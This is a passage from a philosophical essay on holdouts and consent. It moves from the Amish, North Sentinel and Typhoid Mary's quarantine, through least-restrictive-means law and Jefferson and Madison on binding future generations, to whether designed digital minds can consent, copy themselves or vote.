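Joel Feinberg argued in *The Child's Right to an Open Future* (1980) that adults hold some of a child's rights in trust. A six-year-old can't choose an occupation, but her parents can violate her right to choose one as an adult by making sure she is fit for only one.

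No upbringing keeps every future open. A child who attends Chicago public schools is very unlikely to become Amish. Feinberg's right to an open future is more plausible as a right to at least enough education to make a living outside the community. Whether eight grades are enough depends on the job market, and they were probably closer to enough in 1972 than now. A state could also offer free schooling and pension credits to adults who leave, without forcing anyone into high school.

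Even that minimum cannot be met on North Sentinel, because showing a child there another way to live would risk her life and her family's.

### Why governments could hold back

The exemption cost little because the Amish were few. They now number about 400,000, or roughly one American in 800. Stevens's point about savings depends on the group being small, because today's workers pay for today's pensions. If half the workforce took the exemption, the other half would have to support everyone who had already retired. The Amish population has been doubling about every 20 years, so the exemption will not always cost as little as it did in 1965.

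Neither group has posed much danger to outsiders. The islanders attack people who come near, and a fisherman whose engine fails can avoid them only by luck. The Amish are pacifists, but they can spread disease. In 2014 unvaccinated travellers brought measles from the Philippines to Amish communities in Ohio, and 383 people caught it, nearly all of them Amish. Health workers contained the outbreak partly by offering vaccination, which thousands accepted. If the infection had been more dangerous or had spread more widely among their neighbours, the state would have been much less patient with the Amish.

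Both governments also chose restraint when they could have used force. India could land on North Sentinel at any time, and Congress could repeal the Amish tax exemption. India has shown less restraint on Great Nicobar, an island in the same territory. It is home to the Shompen, some of whom also live in isolation. Mongabay reports that the government has proposed, without the Shompen's consent, a large development project that overlaps their homes and foraging grounds.

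## Mary Mallon and the limits of quarantine

Like Amish farmers, the Irish immigrant Mary Mallon wanted the authorities to leave her alone, but she carried typhoid and cooked for wealthy families in and around New York. In the summer of 1906, six of the eleven people in a rented house on Long Island fell ill with typhoid fever, which then killed about one patient in ten. The owner feared that nobody would rent the house again and hired a sanitary engineer, George Soper, to find the cause.

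In *Typhoid Mary*, Soper (1919) describes ruling out the water, milk and local clams before learning that the family had changed cooks about three weeks before the outbreak. He traced eight families that Mallon, the new cook, had worked for and found typhoid in seven of them, with 26 cases and one death, though she seemed healthy herself. Soper thought the bacteria had passed from her hands into ice cream with fresh peaches, since heat would have killed them in a cooked dish.

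When Soper asked Mallon for samples of blood, urine and faeces, she came at him with a carving fork. She didn't believe she carried the disease, and pointed out that she had helped to nurse the sick in one household. In March 1907 health officials took her away with the help of the police. Tests found typhoid bacteria in her stools for most of that year, except for about a month in the autumn. The city moved her to a cottage on North Brother Island, in the East River, and kept her there until 1910.

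In 1909 Mallon asked a court to free her. Her side argued she had committed no crime, had received no hearing and was in effect serving a life sentence. According to a medical news column of the time, *The Budapest Congress*, Justice Erlanger expressed sympathy but said the court must protect the community. A new health commissioner, Ernst Lederle, released her in February 1910 on her promise to stop cooking for others and to report every three months. She worked in a laundry for a while and then disappeared. Early in 1915, typhoid infected 25 people at a maternity hospital in Manhattan and killed two. Mallon had been working there as a cook under the name "Mary Brown". The city sent her back to the island, where she died in 1938, having spent about 26 years in confinement in total.

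### What else the city could have tried

By then officials had recorded more than 400 healthy carriers, and most were free. Tony Labella caused 87 cases and two deaths, evaded the health department's restrictions, and then caused another 35 cases and three deaths. Officials helped him find work outside the food trade. Alphonse Cotils broke an order to stay out of the bakery he owned. In 1924 a judge gave him a suspended sentence, saying he could not legally imprison a man "on account of his health".

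Labella's 122 cases are more than twice the highest estimate for Mallon (57), so the danger Mallon posed can't fully explain why the city treated her so much more harshly. She was the first healthy carrier identified in the United States, she fought the officials who came for her, and newspapers made her famous. Historians also think that being a working-class Irish woman counted against her.

The alternative was paid work in another trade. Lederle helped her find the laundry job, but domestic work of that kind paid significantly less than cooking, according to the National Museum of Health and Medicine's *Typhoid Mary/Mary Mallon*. PBS's *Typhoid Mary* adds that nobody trained her for work comparable to cooking, and that no welfare system existed to support her. Suppose a cook earned 50 a month and a laundress 20. The city could have paid Mallon the difference for as long as she kept reporting,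 giving her a reason not to disappear.

Nobody knows whether she would have accepted. PBS suggests she might have come to respect the officials' position if they had shown more respect for hers, though Soper says he explained his suspicions to her as tactfully as he could. She also refused to let surgeons remove her gallbladder, where the bacteria mostly live. Forcing the operation on her would hardly have been milder than confinement, and it probably wouldn't have worked, since the department removed the gallbladders of five other carriers and cured none of them.

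The case for confining her was much stronger in 1915 than in 1907, because she had broken her promise, used a false name and cooked in a hospital. But it later weakened. From 1918 the department let her leave the island on day trips, and by 1925 she was working in the island's laboratory, where a supervisor found her dependable. If officials trusted her to return from a day in the city, they could perhaps have let her live there with a laboratory job and regular inspections. She also baked cakes on the island and sold them to patients and staff, which is hard to reconcile with the reason for confining her.

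### The least restrictive means standard

Lawyers would now judge Mallon's confinement by the standard of least restrictive means. Courts and legal experts developed it piece by piece, and in its fullest form it requires six things:

1. The danger is real, and more than a fear of what might happen.
2. The measure reduces that danger.
3. No milder measure would work as well.
4. The loss of liberty is in proportion to the harm prevented.
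5. The person can challenge the measure, and an independent body reviews it regularly.
6. The measure ends when the danger ends.

In 1902, Cambridge, Massachusetts, ordered its residents to get vaccinated against smallpox. Henning Jacobson refused, saying that a childhood vaccination had made him very ill, and the city fined him $5. In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine. It held that a community may defend itself against an epidemic, and that individual liberty may have to yield "under the pressure of great dangers". It also warned that judges could intervene if officials went far beyond what public safety reasonably required. But the Court asked only whether vaccination had a real connection to public health, and left the choice of method to the legislature. The judges who kept Mallon on her island in 1909 relied on this decision, although a case about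 a $5 fine is weak authority for confining someone indefinitely.

The requirement to look for a milder measure became prominent through *Shelton v. Tucker* (1960), a case about teachers. Arkansas required everyone who taught in its public schools and colleges to list each organisation they had belonged to or supported in the previous five years. B. T. Shelton, who had taught in Little Rock for 25 years and belonged to the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, declined and lost his job. The Supreme Court agreed that Arkansas could check whether its teachers were fit, but it struck down the law because a government may not broadly stifle personal liberties when it could achieve its purpose more narrowly. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Shelton v. Tucker* traces the name "least restrictive means test" to this approach. The justices noted that governments had more leeway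 in some other areas of law, so their decision didn't directly settle what a health department may do.

The *Siracusa Principles* (1985), drafted by legal experts in 1984 and published by the UN Economic and Social Council, apply the idea to human rights more widely. They set out when a state may limit the rights in the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The state must use no more restrictive means than its purpose requires, and the burden of justifying the restriction falls on the state. For emergencies, when a state suspends some rights altogether, the danger must be actual, clear, present or imminent. The principles also rule out indefinite detention and require an independent tribunal to review the case of anyone held without charge. They are influential but do not bind states as a treaty does.

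The European Court of Human Rights eventually applied the standard to Eie Enhorn, a Swede who learned in 1994 that he had HIV and had unknowingly infected a younger man. A medical officer told him to inform his partners, use condoms, limit his drinking and keep his appointments. He missed five appointments in two months, and in February 1995 a Swedish court ordered him into hospital isolation for three months. Courts kept extending the order for almost seven years. Enhorn repeatedly ran away, so he spent only about a year and a half in hospital, and there was no evidence that he infected anyone while he was free.

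In *Enhorn v. Sweden* (2005), the European court held that a state may detain someone to stop an infection only if the disease is dangerous to the public and detention is the last resort. The authorities must first have considered milder measures and found them insufficient. The detention loses its basis once either condition is no longer met. Nobody disputed that HIV, the infection in this case, was dangerous. Sweden said it had tried voluntary measures for five months before the first detention order, but it lost because it could not name any it had considered in the years afterwards. According to *Defining the grounds for compulsory isolation of a patient*, in the Health and Human Rights Resource Guide, the World Health Organization likewise accepts forced isolation for drug-resistant tuberculosis only after all voluntary measures have failed.

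One of the judges, Jean-Paul Costa, agreed with the result but complained that the judgment didn't identify any milder measures either. He also thought the Swedish authorities had contradicted themselves. If Enhorn was so dangerous, they should have tried harder to find him when he ran away, and if he wasn't, they had no reason to keep renewing the order.

### What the isolated are owed

The Swedish law that applied to Enhorn required hospitals to offer isolated people care, help, suitable work and at least an hour outdoors each day, but it did not treat isolation as a service the public should pay them for. Laws on shorter quarantines sometimes come closer to doing so. In 2020 the United States required many employers to give workers quarantined because of Covid-19 up to two weeks of leave at full pay, subject to a daily limit. Germany's infection law also covers healthy carriers like Mallon.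 If officials bar a carrier from her usual job, the state replaces her lost earnings for six weeks and pays less after that.

Two weeks' wages are reasonable compensation for two weeks at home, but Mallon's wages would not have made up for 26 years on an island. Someone in long isolation also loses friends, privacy and the chance to choose another life. These losses grow with time, while most wage-replacement schemes pay less the longer they continue.

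The law is clearer about what a state owes people it wrongly isolates. The Siracusa Principles call for compensation for people who suffer injustice through emergency measures, and the European court awarded Enhorn €12,000, or about €23 for each day he spent in hospital. But a carrier the state rightly isolates may be just as blameless, and she gives up far more than anyone else for other people's safety. Nozick's principle of compensation for bans on risky actions would entitle her to payment even though her isolation is justified.

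Supporting her may also make a milder measure possible. PBS argues that people who endanger others are more likely to cooperate if they keep their economic security and expect fair treatment. In 1919 Chicago quarantined another healthy carrier, Jennie Barmore, who cooked for the lodgers in her boarding house. An accident had disabled her husband, and the boarding house was the couple's only income. Without support, a carrier in that position has to choose between obeying the order and earning a living. If she disobeys, officials can hardly claim the milder measure failed, because they never made it possible for her to follow it.

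### How much risk may remain

Suppose a holdout has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a disaster that would kill 1,000 people. That amounts to 10 expected deaths a year. The signatories can monitor the holdout, ban its one dangerous activity, or isolate it completely.

| Measure | Reduction in risk | Expected deaths a year that remain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 10 |
| Monitoring | 95% | 0.5 |
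| Ban on one activity | 99% | 0.1 |
| Full isolation | 99.9% | 0.01 |

Taken literally, the requirement that no milder measure would work as well can never rule out isolation here, because no milder measure does. The others first have to decide how much risk they will accept, and the requirement doesn't determine what that limit should be. If they accept 1 expected death a year, monitoring is enough and they may not go further without the holdout's agreement. If their limit is 0.2, they need the ban, and if it is 0.05, they need isolation. If it is 0.001, even isolation isn't enough.

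Comparing the deaths prevented with the burden of isolation helps a little. Replacing the ban with isolation would prevent 0.09 expected deaths a year, or one death about every eleven years. Isolating a whole community for eleven years to save one life seems excessive, but people will disagree about whether isolating one person would be.

A fairer limit is the level of risk that the others already accept from one another. New York had between 3,000 and 4,500 typhoid cases a year at the start of the century. Soper reports that 2 to 3 per cent of typhoid patients became chronic carriers, which implies between 60 and 135 new carriers in the city every year. New York let nearly all of them move about freely, so it had little ground for demanding that Mallon pose almost no risk. Similarly, if members of a framework allow each other activities that cause 0.5 expected deaths a year, they can't fairly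 isolate an outsider for causing 0.1.

Once the limit is fixed, the holdout can have some say in how to meet it, though choosing a method doesn't amount to consenting to the restriction itself. With a limit of 1 expected death a year, monitoring, the ban and isolation would each be enough. A community that hates surveillance might prefer to give up the dangerous activity, and the others would have no good reason to refuse.

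Much larger disasters push the standard towards isolation. If the same holdout had a 1 per cent yearly chance of killing all 8 billion people, monitoring would leave 4 million expected deaths a year, the ban 800,000 and isolation 80,000. Replacing the ban with isolation would prevent 720,000 expected deaths a year, and hardly any loss of liberty for one holdout could outweigh that. Killing the holdout might reduce the risk further, so the arithmetic would favour that too. The Siracusa Principles forbid states to suspend the right to life even in an emergency, but that limit comes from a view about what nobody may do to a person and could not be derived from expected deaths.

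These calculations are also easy to abuse. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a billion people comes to 1,000 expected deaths, a hundred times as many as the holdout in the table causes, and nobody can reliably tell a one-in-a-million chance from no chance. Officials who want to isolate someone could justify it by imagining a sufficiently terrible disaster. Requiring evidence of an actual danger prevents this. But if the first disaster could leave no chance of recovery, waiting for clear evidence may mean acting too late, and it is hard to see how any rule could fully avoid both mistakes.

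### Danger and refusal

Quarantine is a response to danger, so nobody may use it against a harmless holdout merely for refusing to join. But a refusal can be evidence of danger. Mallon insisted that she carried no disease, which made her less likely to wash her hands carefully or stay out of kitchens, and officials could reasonably take that into account.

It is easy to slide from treating refusal as evidence to treating it as an offence. Soper wrote that after Mallon broke her parole, whatever rights she had once had as an innocent victim "were now lost", which is a reason for punishing someone. The historian Robert Joy, quoted by PBS, thought in 1994 that her return to cooking verged on assault and possibly murder. If she had committed a crime, the city could have tried her, and she could have defended herself and might have received a sentence with an end date. But the city never charged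 her, as the ABA Journal points out, so she had neither the protections of a criminal trial nor the prospect of release that an innocent patient should have.

Sweden told the European court that it was not punishing Enhorn, and that it hoped isolation would change his attitude and behaviour. The medical officer opposed his release partly because Enhorn refused to see the hospital's psychiatrist and psychologist, although the officer's original instructions hadn't required him to see either. Enhorn told an outside psychiatrist that he would feel ashamed to cooperate with the hospital's staff after fighting them for so long. Someone can take every precaution and still hate the people who ordered them. If the authorities wouldn't release a person who reliably followed the precautions but never admitted that they were necessary, they are detaining that person for disagreeing with them.

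Jacobson's case looks different because he was healthy and the state fined him for refusing vaccination. Massachusetts could answer that any unvaccinated person adds to the danger during a smallpox epidemic, and that the rule applied to every adult in the city. But the state was punishing him for breaking a general rule, not isolating him. As a way of dealing with holdouts, the fine is a mild kind of forced inclusion, and it needs a justification for making him subject to the rule.

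A holdout's refusal may also persuade others to refuse. Rawls compared doctrines that reject democratic freedoms to disease, but a person can consider an argument and reject it, and nobody can reject a typhoid infection that way. If the members could isolate holdouts for being persuasive, they could isolate every effective critic on the same grounds.

### Confining the harmless with the dangerous

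Group quarantine seems to break the rule against isolating harmless people. In *Jacobson*, the Supreme Court gave the example of an American who arrives on a ship where some passengers have had cholera or yellow fever. Even if he seems healthy, officials may hold him until an inspection shows that the danger has passed.

Suppose the ship carries 200 passengers and 4 of them are infected, but nobody yet knows which. As far as anyone can tell, each passenger has a 2 per cent chance of being infected. Because officials can't yet tell the 196 harmless passengers from the other 4, they may reasonably hold everyone for five days if an inspection takes that long. They may not delay the inspection to save money, and once it identifies the 4, they have no reason to keep the rest. They also have to keep the passengers apart while they wait, because otherwise people who arrived healthy might catch the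 disease in quarantine.

In 1900, San Francisco officials closed off Chinatown because of a suspected outbreak of plague. They drew the boundary to leave out buildings occupied by white residents, using ancestry in place of evidence about who was infected. In *Jew Ho v. Williamson*, a federal court struck down the quarantine because it discriminated against Chinese residents, and because confining thousands of people together was more likely to spread plague than to stop it.

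A holdout state raises a harder problem than the ship. Suppose its government runs one dangerous laboratory in a country of 10 million people. The members know that nearly everyone there is harmless, but they can't reach the laboratory, so they close the whole border. Unlike the ship's inspectors, they can't appeal to uncertainty. Their only excuse is that they can't stop the dangerous people without also confining the rest, and they lose it once they can stop the laboratory alone.

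Until then, the members owe the other residents more than they owe the government. They should let in food and medicine that can't help the laboratory, and let people leave after checking that they carry nothing dangerous. If, to pressure the government, the members turn away families who have passed the check, they are using people they know to be harmless to make someone else give in.

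## People born or created after the founding

Children born after the founding had no say in whether their country joined the framework or stayed out behind a closed border. If lifespans stay about the same, everyone who took part in the founding will be dead within about a century, but an AI enforcer could keep the rules in place indefinitely.

On 6 September 1789 Thomas Jefferson, then the American minister in Paris, asked whether one generation has a right to bind another. His letter, *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, starts from the principle that the earth belongs "in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and keep what it produces but may not use it up. Jefferson inferred that the dead cannot bind the living to their debts or laws, and that one generation stands to the next as one independent nation does to another.

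### Jefferson's nineteen years

Jefferson first imagined people who all turn 21 on the same day and all die 34 years later. At 21 they could take out a loan for 34 years, at 22 for 33, and at 54 for only one, because any longer debt would fall on their successors.

Real generations overlap, so Jefferson looked for the point at which half the adults who had agreed to something would be dead. He used the French naturalist Buffon's table of 23,994 deaths by age, and imagined a society in which that many people are born every year and die at the ages in the table. It always has 617,703 inhabitants, of whom 348,417 are over 21, and half of those adults die within 18 years and 8 months. Jefferson rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that every debt, law and constitution expires then. He called enforcing one for longer "an act of force, and not of right".

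The figure depends on how long people live. If everyone lived to 81 and every age group were the same size, half the adults alive at the founding would be dead after 30 years. If medicine stopped ageing, the term might never end. Jefferson counted deaths, which gives the same result as counting newcomers when the population is constant. In a growing population, newcomers become the majority before half the founders have died. A society that could copy minds as software might have a majority of newcomers within weeks, while every founder was still alive. It seems better to count newcomers, because they had no say.

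Even in Jefferson's society, the rule helps majorities more than individuals. The political philosopher Michael Otsuka, quoted in *If the past is another country, how about a declaration of independence?* (Bertram 2004), objects that it does nothing for people who have just come of age. Someone who turns 21 the day after a vote has to wait until he is nearly 40 for the next one. If a law needs the consent of the people under it, it needs his consent now. If it doesn't, it is hard to see why it should end because other people have died.

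Jefferson considered simply letting each generation repeal the laws it dislikes, but he thought this would be enough only if a majority could always get its way. In practice, factions capture public councils, bribery corrupts them and representation is unequal, so a bad law can stay in force after it has lost majority support. If laws expire automatically, the people who want to keep them have to get them passed again.

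### Madison's reply

James Madison replied on 4 February 1790, in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, that he liked the idea but doubted that it suited "the course of human affairs".

On debts, he argued that nature entitles the living only to the earth in its natural state, so they owe something for the improvements they enjoy that the dead made. A debt taken on to repel an invasion, for example, benefits people for generations. Suppose a town borrows 100 for a sea wall that lasts 50 years and prevents damage worth 4 a year. After 19 years, the wall has 31 years of protection left, worth 124, so it seems fair for the people who get that protection to repay part of the debt.

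Madison's test is whether the burdens a generation passes on exceed the benefits. Jefferson imagined that the French under Louis XV had borrowed from Genoa, spent the money on eating and drinking, and agreed to pay nothing for 19 years and then 12⅝ per cent of the original loan every year forever (5 per cent interest on the loan plus 19 years of compounded unpaid interest). This debt fails Madison's test, so he would cancel it too. He wrote that he would be pleased to see the United States announce Jefferson's principle as a "salutary curb" on burdening posterity, but that he had little hope of it. On debts, Madison has the better rule, and it keeps most of what Jefferson wanted.

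In *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, the law professor Ilan Wurman extends the argument to the American Constitution, treating it as an improvement that puts the living in debt to the dead. A framework that had prevented a world war would be a far greater improvement than a sea wall. But a debt for a benefit is limited, and people can repay it. The heirs may owe money for the wall without having to obey its builders about where to put the next one.

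Madison's second worry was a gap in the law. If a constitution expired on a fixed date and people could not agree on another, they would have no government. If ordinary laws expired, most property rights would lapse too, and those who wanted the old rules back would fight those who wanted new ones. Land would lose value as the date approached, and shrewd people would profit from everyone else's uncertainty. He also answered Jefferson's point about repeal by arguing that the obstacles that protect a bad law from repeal would also stop a legislature from renewing a good one. Had Rhode Island's law against murder needed renewing in the spring of 1787, it could have lapsed because the state's two houses were quarreling over sending delegates to the convention.

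This objection is stronger against a framework than against an ordinary constitution. If a ban on some weapon lapsed for a week, somebody might build one in that time, and no later vote could undo that.

Jefferson assumed that a majority of the living may bind the rest. Madison's last argument was that the law of nature gives a majority no such right, because people must first agree unanimously to decide by majority. If newcomers don't tacitly accept that rule, either each of them must accept it expressly, or everyone must re-enact every law unanimously whenever someone comes of age. Madison saw no way to avoid both outcomes except to hold that people assent tacitly when they don't object.

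This is a good reply to Jefferson, but it shows only that governments need tacit assent, not that anyone gives it. The political theorist Jacob Levy, commenting on Bertram's essay, thinks the problem must defeat either consent theory or the idea that any state could be legitimate. Madison also inferred assent only "where no positive dissent appears", so his doctrine does not cover a holdout who comes of age and says no.

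### Tacit consent with nowhere to go

Locke tried to explain how people born under a government come to owe it obedience. He thought a father's promises cannot bind his son, and a child is the subject of no country until he is old enough to choose one. In his account, people consent "separately in their turns", as each comes of age, so nobody notices and most conclude they were subjects by birth. He counted inheriting land as tacit consent, along with lodging for a week or travelling on the highway.

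This consent creates a duty that lasts only as long as the enjoyment. Someone who gives up the land may join another commonwealth or help found one in an empty part of the world, but someone who has made an express promise can never leave. Locke adds that living quietly under a country's laws, even for a lifetime, doesn't make anyone a member of it. Most people born under a framework would therefore be like long-staying foreigners, who must obey while they are there but may leave when they like. If the framework covers the earth, they can't leave, so a duty that Locke compared to a guest's would bind them for life, as an express promise would.

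David Hume, in *Of the Original Contract* (1748), denied that staying in a country shows consent to its government, even when other countries exist. A poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives on each day's wages cannot freely leave, and Hume compared him to a man carried aboard a ship. Hume also thought that people consent only if they believe the choice is theirs, and that most people believe they owe allegiance by birth. His best example of tacit consent is a foreigner who learns a country's laws and then settles there, but nobody could arrive from outside a worldwide framework.

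Hume considered Jefferson's imaginary generation some forty years before Jefferson did. If human beings came and went all at once, like silkworms and butterflies, each new generation might choose its own government. But one person dies and another is born every hour, so Hume thought that newcomers must conform to the established constitution if it is to be stable. This is a good reason not to remake the constitution constantly, but it doesn't justify never asking newcomers whether they accept it, because people can pick an arbitrary date for that decision, as they do for elections.

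Otsuka (2006), in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian*, tries to make residence count as real consent by giving people better alternatives than Hume's passenger had. In his view, people may take unowned land and other resources only if they leave enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. A person who rejects every government could use her share to get a plot of land, declare it a sovereign territory with herself as the only citizen, and enforce her own laws there. If no ungoverned land remains, she may secede.

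Otsuka admits that most people would find life alone on a plot a poor alternative. He therefore also requires a wide range of societies that differ in politics, culture and how urban they are, and enough resources for each person to move between them and do well in several. He favours a confederation of small self-governing towns and regions. Some of these might be highly illiberal, since free and equal people may choose strict rules for themselves.

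A framework with three rules could leave room for all these societies. But someone who picks one society over ten others has consented to that society, and not to the rules that all eleven share. For those rules Otsuka's theory requires the plot, and if the ban on dangerous AI training still applies there, its owner isn't sovereign. The plots would also be small. The world has about 149 million square kilometres of land, so an equal division among 8 billion people gives each a little under two hectares, counting ice and desert, and every doubling of the population halves it. (Otsuka wants shares to offer equal opportunity for welfare, not equal area, but that only makes the division harder.)

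Bertram suggests that such demanding conditions might be a reason to stop basing authority on consent, and perhaps they are. The founders could then defend the rules by pointing to the dangers they prevent, but they could no longer say that newcomers had agreed.

### What makers owe the people they make

The unborn can't be asked beforehand, since, as *Libertarian Theories of Intergenerational Justice* observes, nobody can obtain the consent of people who live at another time. In section 28 of the *Doctrine of Right*, Kant says that because parents bring a person into the world without his consent and on their own initiative, they must make him content with his condition as far as they can. They may not treat him as their property, and once he grows up they can't demand repayment for raising him, though he owes them gratitude.

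*Kant's Justification of Parental Duties* (2016) interprets this duty as compensation for having created the child's need for happiness. It also finds in Kant's reasoning an argument against having children, which his belief in nature's purposes overrides. Even without that argument, what parents owe a child resembles what Nozick's association owes an independent. In both cases people impose something on a person for reasons of their own, and they still owe him compensation even if he never objected.

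To make a child content, human parents have to feed, teach and care for her. Someone who makes a digital mind, one that runs on a computer, might have an easier method, which is to design it to be content with whatever it gets.

It is uncertain whether any existing AI has experiences or interests of its own. Bradley and Saad (2025) hold in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* that a system merits moral consideration if the evidence gives a non-negligible chance that it has moral interests. The questions about consent arise for any system that passes that test and can understand what it is agreeing to.

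### Consent by design

The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020), imagine a conscious space probe designed to want to fly into the sun for the sake of science. It gladly does so and burns up. Schwitzgebel and Garza think this wrongs the probe. They argue that anyone who creates minds with human moral standing should give them enough self-respect to value their own lives, and the freedom to explore values other than those their makers prefer.

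*Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "subordinate agent", adapted from Aristotle's account of the natural slave. One article requires an AI assistant to recognise subordination as "natural and beneficial". If developers trained a model on that article and then asked whether subordination was good for it, a yes would show that the training had worked but would be no evidence about what was good for the model.

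The best defence of designed consent is that nobody chooses the genes or upbringing that shape their values, and if that voided consent, nobody could consent to anything. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, note that every culture tries to pass on its norms to children, though they expect more controversy over genetically engineering a child's dispositions. They also propose that two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status however they came into existence. Suppose one mind comes to approve of a framework after years of argument, and a second, identical mind is built already approving of it. By that principle, nobody may treat the second mind worse than the first.

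If the founders design a mind to approve of the framework, its approval may not carry the same moral weight as other consent. Consent matters partly because it shows what suits a person, and partly because it gives someone else a permission they lacked. Founders who design a mind to approve learn nothing from its approval, and they have in effect given themselves permission. Suppose a company creates 1,000 minds with varied values, and 700 of them approve of the framework. That is some evidence in its favour. If the company then deletes the 300 that disapprove and replaces them with copies of the others, approval rises to 100 per cent but is no longer evidence for the framework.

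This also explains why an upbringing usually doesn't void consent. Parents influence their children heavily, but children can still make choices their parents didn't expect, and decent parents accept them. A created mind's consent should count to the extent that the mind could have refused and its makers would have respected the refusal. Some human upbringings would do badly by this standard.

Whether a created mind can consent to being shaped also depends on when the shaping happens. Bradley and Saad imagine Emma, a computer emulation of a human brain that a company builds from scans of thousands of volunteers. She begins as roughly an average of their brains, too incoherent to have beliefs or desires. Once she can think coherently, she could agree or object to further changes, and altering her goals against her will would override a person who already exists. But she could not have agreed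 to the process that turned her into someone who agrees, because there was nobody to ask before it. Bradley and Saad see a strong presumption against creating and aligning such minds until people resolve problems of this kind. They don't recommend creating unaligned ones instead, since a powerful mind with the wrong goals could be catastrophic for everyone else.

In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) take a more permissive view. They think that giving an AI specific motivations is not generally wrong, and that makers should design and treat minds so that those minds are likely to approve of having been created. But they also think makers should avoid creating minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. They require informed consent before anyone puts a capable AI to work, but they don't consider consent reliable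 protection when someone has engineered it or when one unusually compliant mind can copy itself.

The second case is troubling because the original mind may have consented freely. Suppose one worker in 1,000 agrees to work without rest. An employer could copy that worker a million times and have a workforce in which everybody remembers agreeing. A copy has a closer tie to the original's promises than Locke's son has to his father's, and Bostrom and Shulman suggest that related copies may share responsibilities as a person does with her earlier self. But the worker promised one working life, so the promise covers a million copies only if the worker agreed to that as well.

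### Whether a made mind can be a holdout

If founders could fix a digital mind's values perfectly, it would never refuse the framework. Under Estlund's theory, some of the refusals people make are void, whereas perfect design would prevent refusals altogether. The founders could then truthfully report that no digital mind had ever held out, but the report would be worthless because they had designed the minds not to refuse.

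Design is unlikely to be perfect. A mind may draw conclusions its makers did not foresee, or change after years of experience, and makers who followed Schwitzgebel and Garza would have left it free to do so. Such a mind can be a genuine holdout. If its makers would have accepted its agreement as sincere, they can't fairly dismiss its refusal as a manufacturing defect.

Some of these refusals would be dangerous, and the founders might have to restrict the minds that refused. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that misaligned AIs may deserve compensation for restrictions that people place on them for public safety. They propose storing copies of such AIs so that people can compensate them when the danger has passed. No human holdout could be prohibited and compensated in this way. It might not satisfy a mind that wanted to live now rather than be stored.

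Opponents of a framework could also create minds that would refuse to join it. Under Nozick's scheme, the association owed 100 to an independent who had spent nothing on guards and had nothing to spare. If an opponent created 1,000 penniless minds who sincerely wanted to judge their own cases, and the association banned their methods, it would owe them 100,000. Refusing to compensate the minds would be unfair, because they would have done nothing wrong. It would be fairer to make whoever created them pay the compensation.

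### Copies and votes

Suppose 1,000 people are about to vote on whether to keep a framework, with 600 for it and 400 against. One opponent is a digital mind, and she makes 201 copies of herself before the vote. The framework now loses by 601 to 600. If its supporters make copies too, the result will depend on which side can afford more computers.

Births also change electorates, but slowly, and new voters have about two decades to form their own opinions. If a single digital mind and its copies doubled in number every day, they would outnumber 8 billion people after 33 days, given enough hardware. A voting age of 18 would hardly delay them, because Shulman and Bostrom expect that digital minds could think at least thousands of times faster than people. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would live through 18 years in less than a week.

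Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once people can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, society must either change the rule of one person, one vote or regulate the making of minds. One option is for the maker to share her vote with her copies. In the example, the opponent and her 201 copies would each have 1/202 of a vote, and the framework would again win by 600 to 400. This removes the reason to make copies for an election, but it disadvantages the copies, who did not choose to exist. After ten years apart they might disagree about nearly everything, and each could fairly object to having less than half a per cent of a vote.

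Regulating creation puts the burden on the creator. Shulman and Bostrom mention birth quotas, or requiring creators to post a bond to cover their offspring's needs. Such rules would ordinarily violate human parents' reproductive liberty. But Shulman and Bostrom think societies would limit reproduction if anyone could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden waste into a machine, and that similar limits on digital minds might be acceptable for the same reason. The comparison applies to minds that can copy themselves at that speed, but it gives no reason to restrict a digital mind that wants one child.

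### What founders could offer newcomers

Jefferson's proposal to let all laws lapse periodically would give newcomers the most power, but Madison's objection that this would leave gaps seems decisive where the rules prevent catastrophes. Periodic ratification keeps much of the benefit. New York's constitution requires a vote every 20 years on whether to call a convention to revise it, and the existing constitution stays in force whatever the result. In 2017 voters rejected a convention by a wide margin. Because the vote is automatic, no faction can keep the question off the ballot, which addresses a large part of Jefferson's complaint about relying on repeal. A vote to keep the rules is also better evidence of consent than silence, though it does not supply the consent of those who voted against them. More frequent votes shorten the average wait for people who come of age, from nine and a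 half years with a vote every 19 years to two and a half with a vote every five.

No fixed interval between votes suits both humans and digital minds, because a mind running at a thousand times human speed would experience 19 years as 19,000. The founders could instead require a vote whenever newcomers made up half the electorate, but anyone able to create minds in bulk could then trigger a vote at will, so this rule would work only alongside limits on creating them.

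A right to leave at maturity is the only remedy that lets each person decide individually. Amish baptism comes close to it. Children raised outside a framework would need a matching right to join. Leaving requires somewhere to go and the means to live there. A digital mind with no computer of its own would stop running the moment it left, much like Hume's passenger, who can leave the ship only by jumping into the sea and drowning. Its makers could use the bond to buy it hardware.

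Leaving would also achieve less than it seems to. If a framework contains only rules against catastrophic harm, its members have the strongest reasons not to exempt anyone. A person who left could stop paying for the framework, give up its benefits and deny its authority over her, but she still could not build a catastrophic weapon. For many newcomers, a vote on the rules and on who controls the enforcer might be worth more than the right to leave.

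Limits on creating minds stop new minds from swamping that vote, but someone has to decide which minds may be created. Bostrom and Shulman recommend creating minds whose preferences don't conflict strongly with those of the existing population. This would prevent many disputes, but it would also let the first generation keep its future opponents from existing. To reduce that danger, the founders could let makers design minds to abhor killing, which most parents try to teach anyway, but forbid them to build in approval of the framework. Minds designed this way could still object to the authority that prevents killing.

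## Two draft AI treaties and the countries outside them

Researchers have drafted two treaties that would limit who may build the most powerful AI, and both set terms for countries that refuse to sign. States, rather than transformative AI, would enforce them. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in California, wrote one to prevent superintelligence. Forethought's draft would have superintelligence built under the control of a small group of countries. No government has adopted either treaty.

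### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

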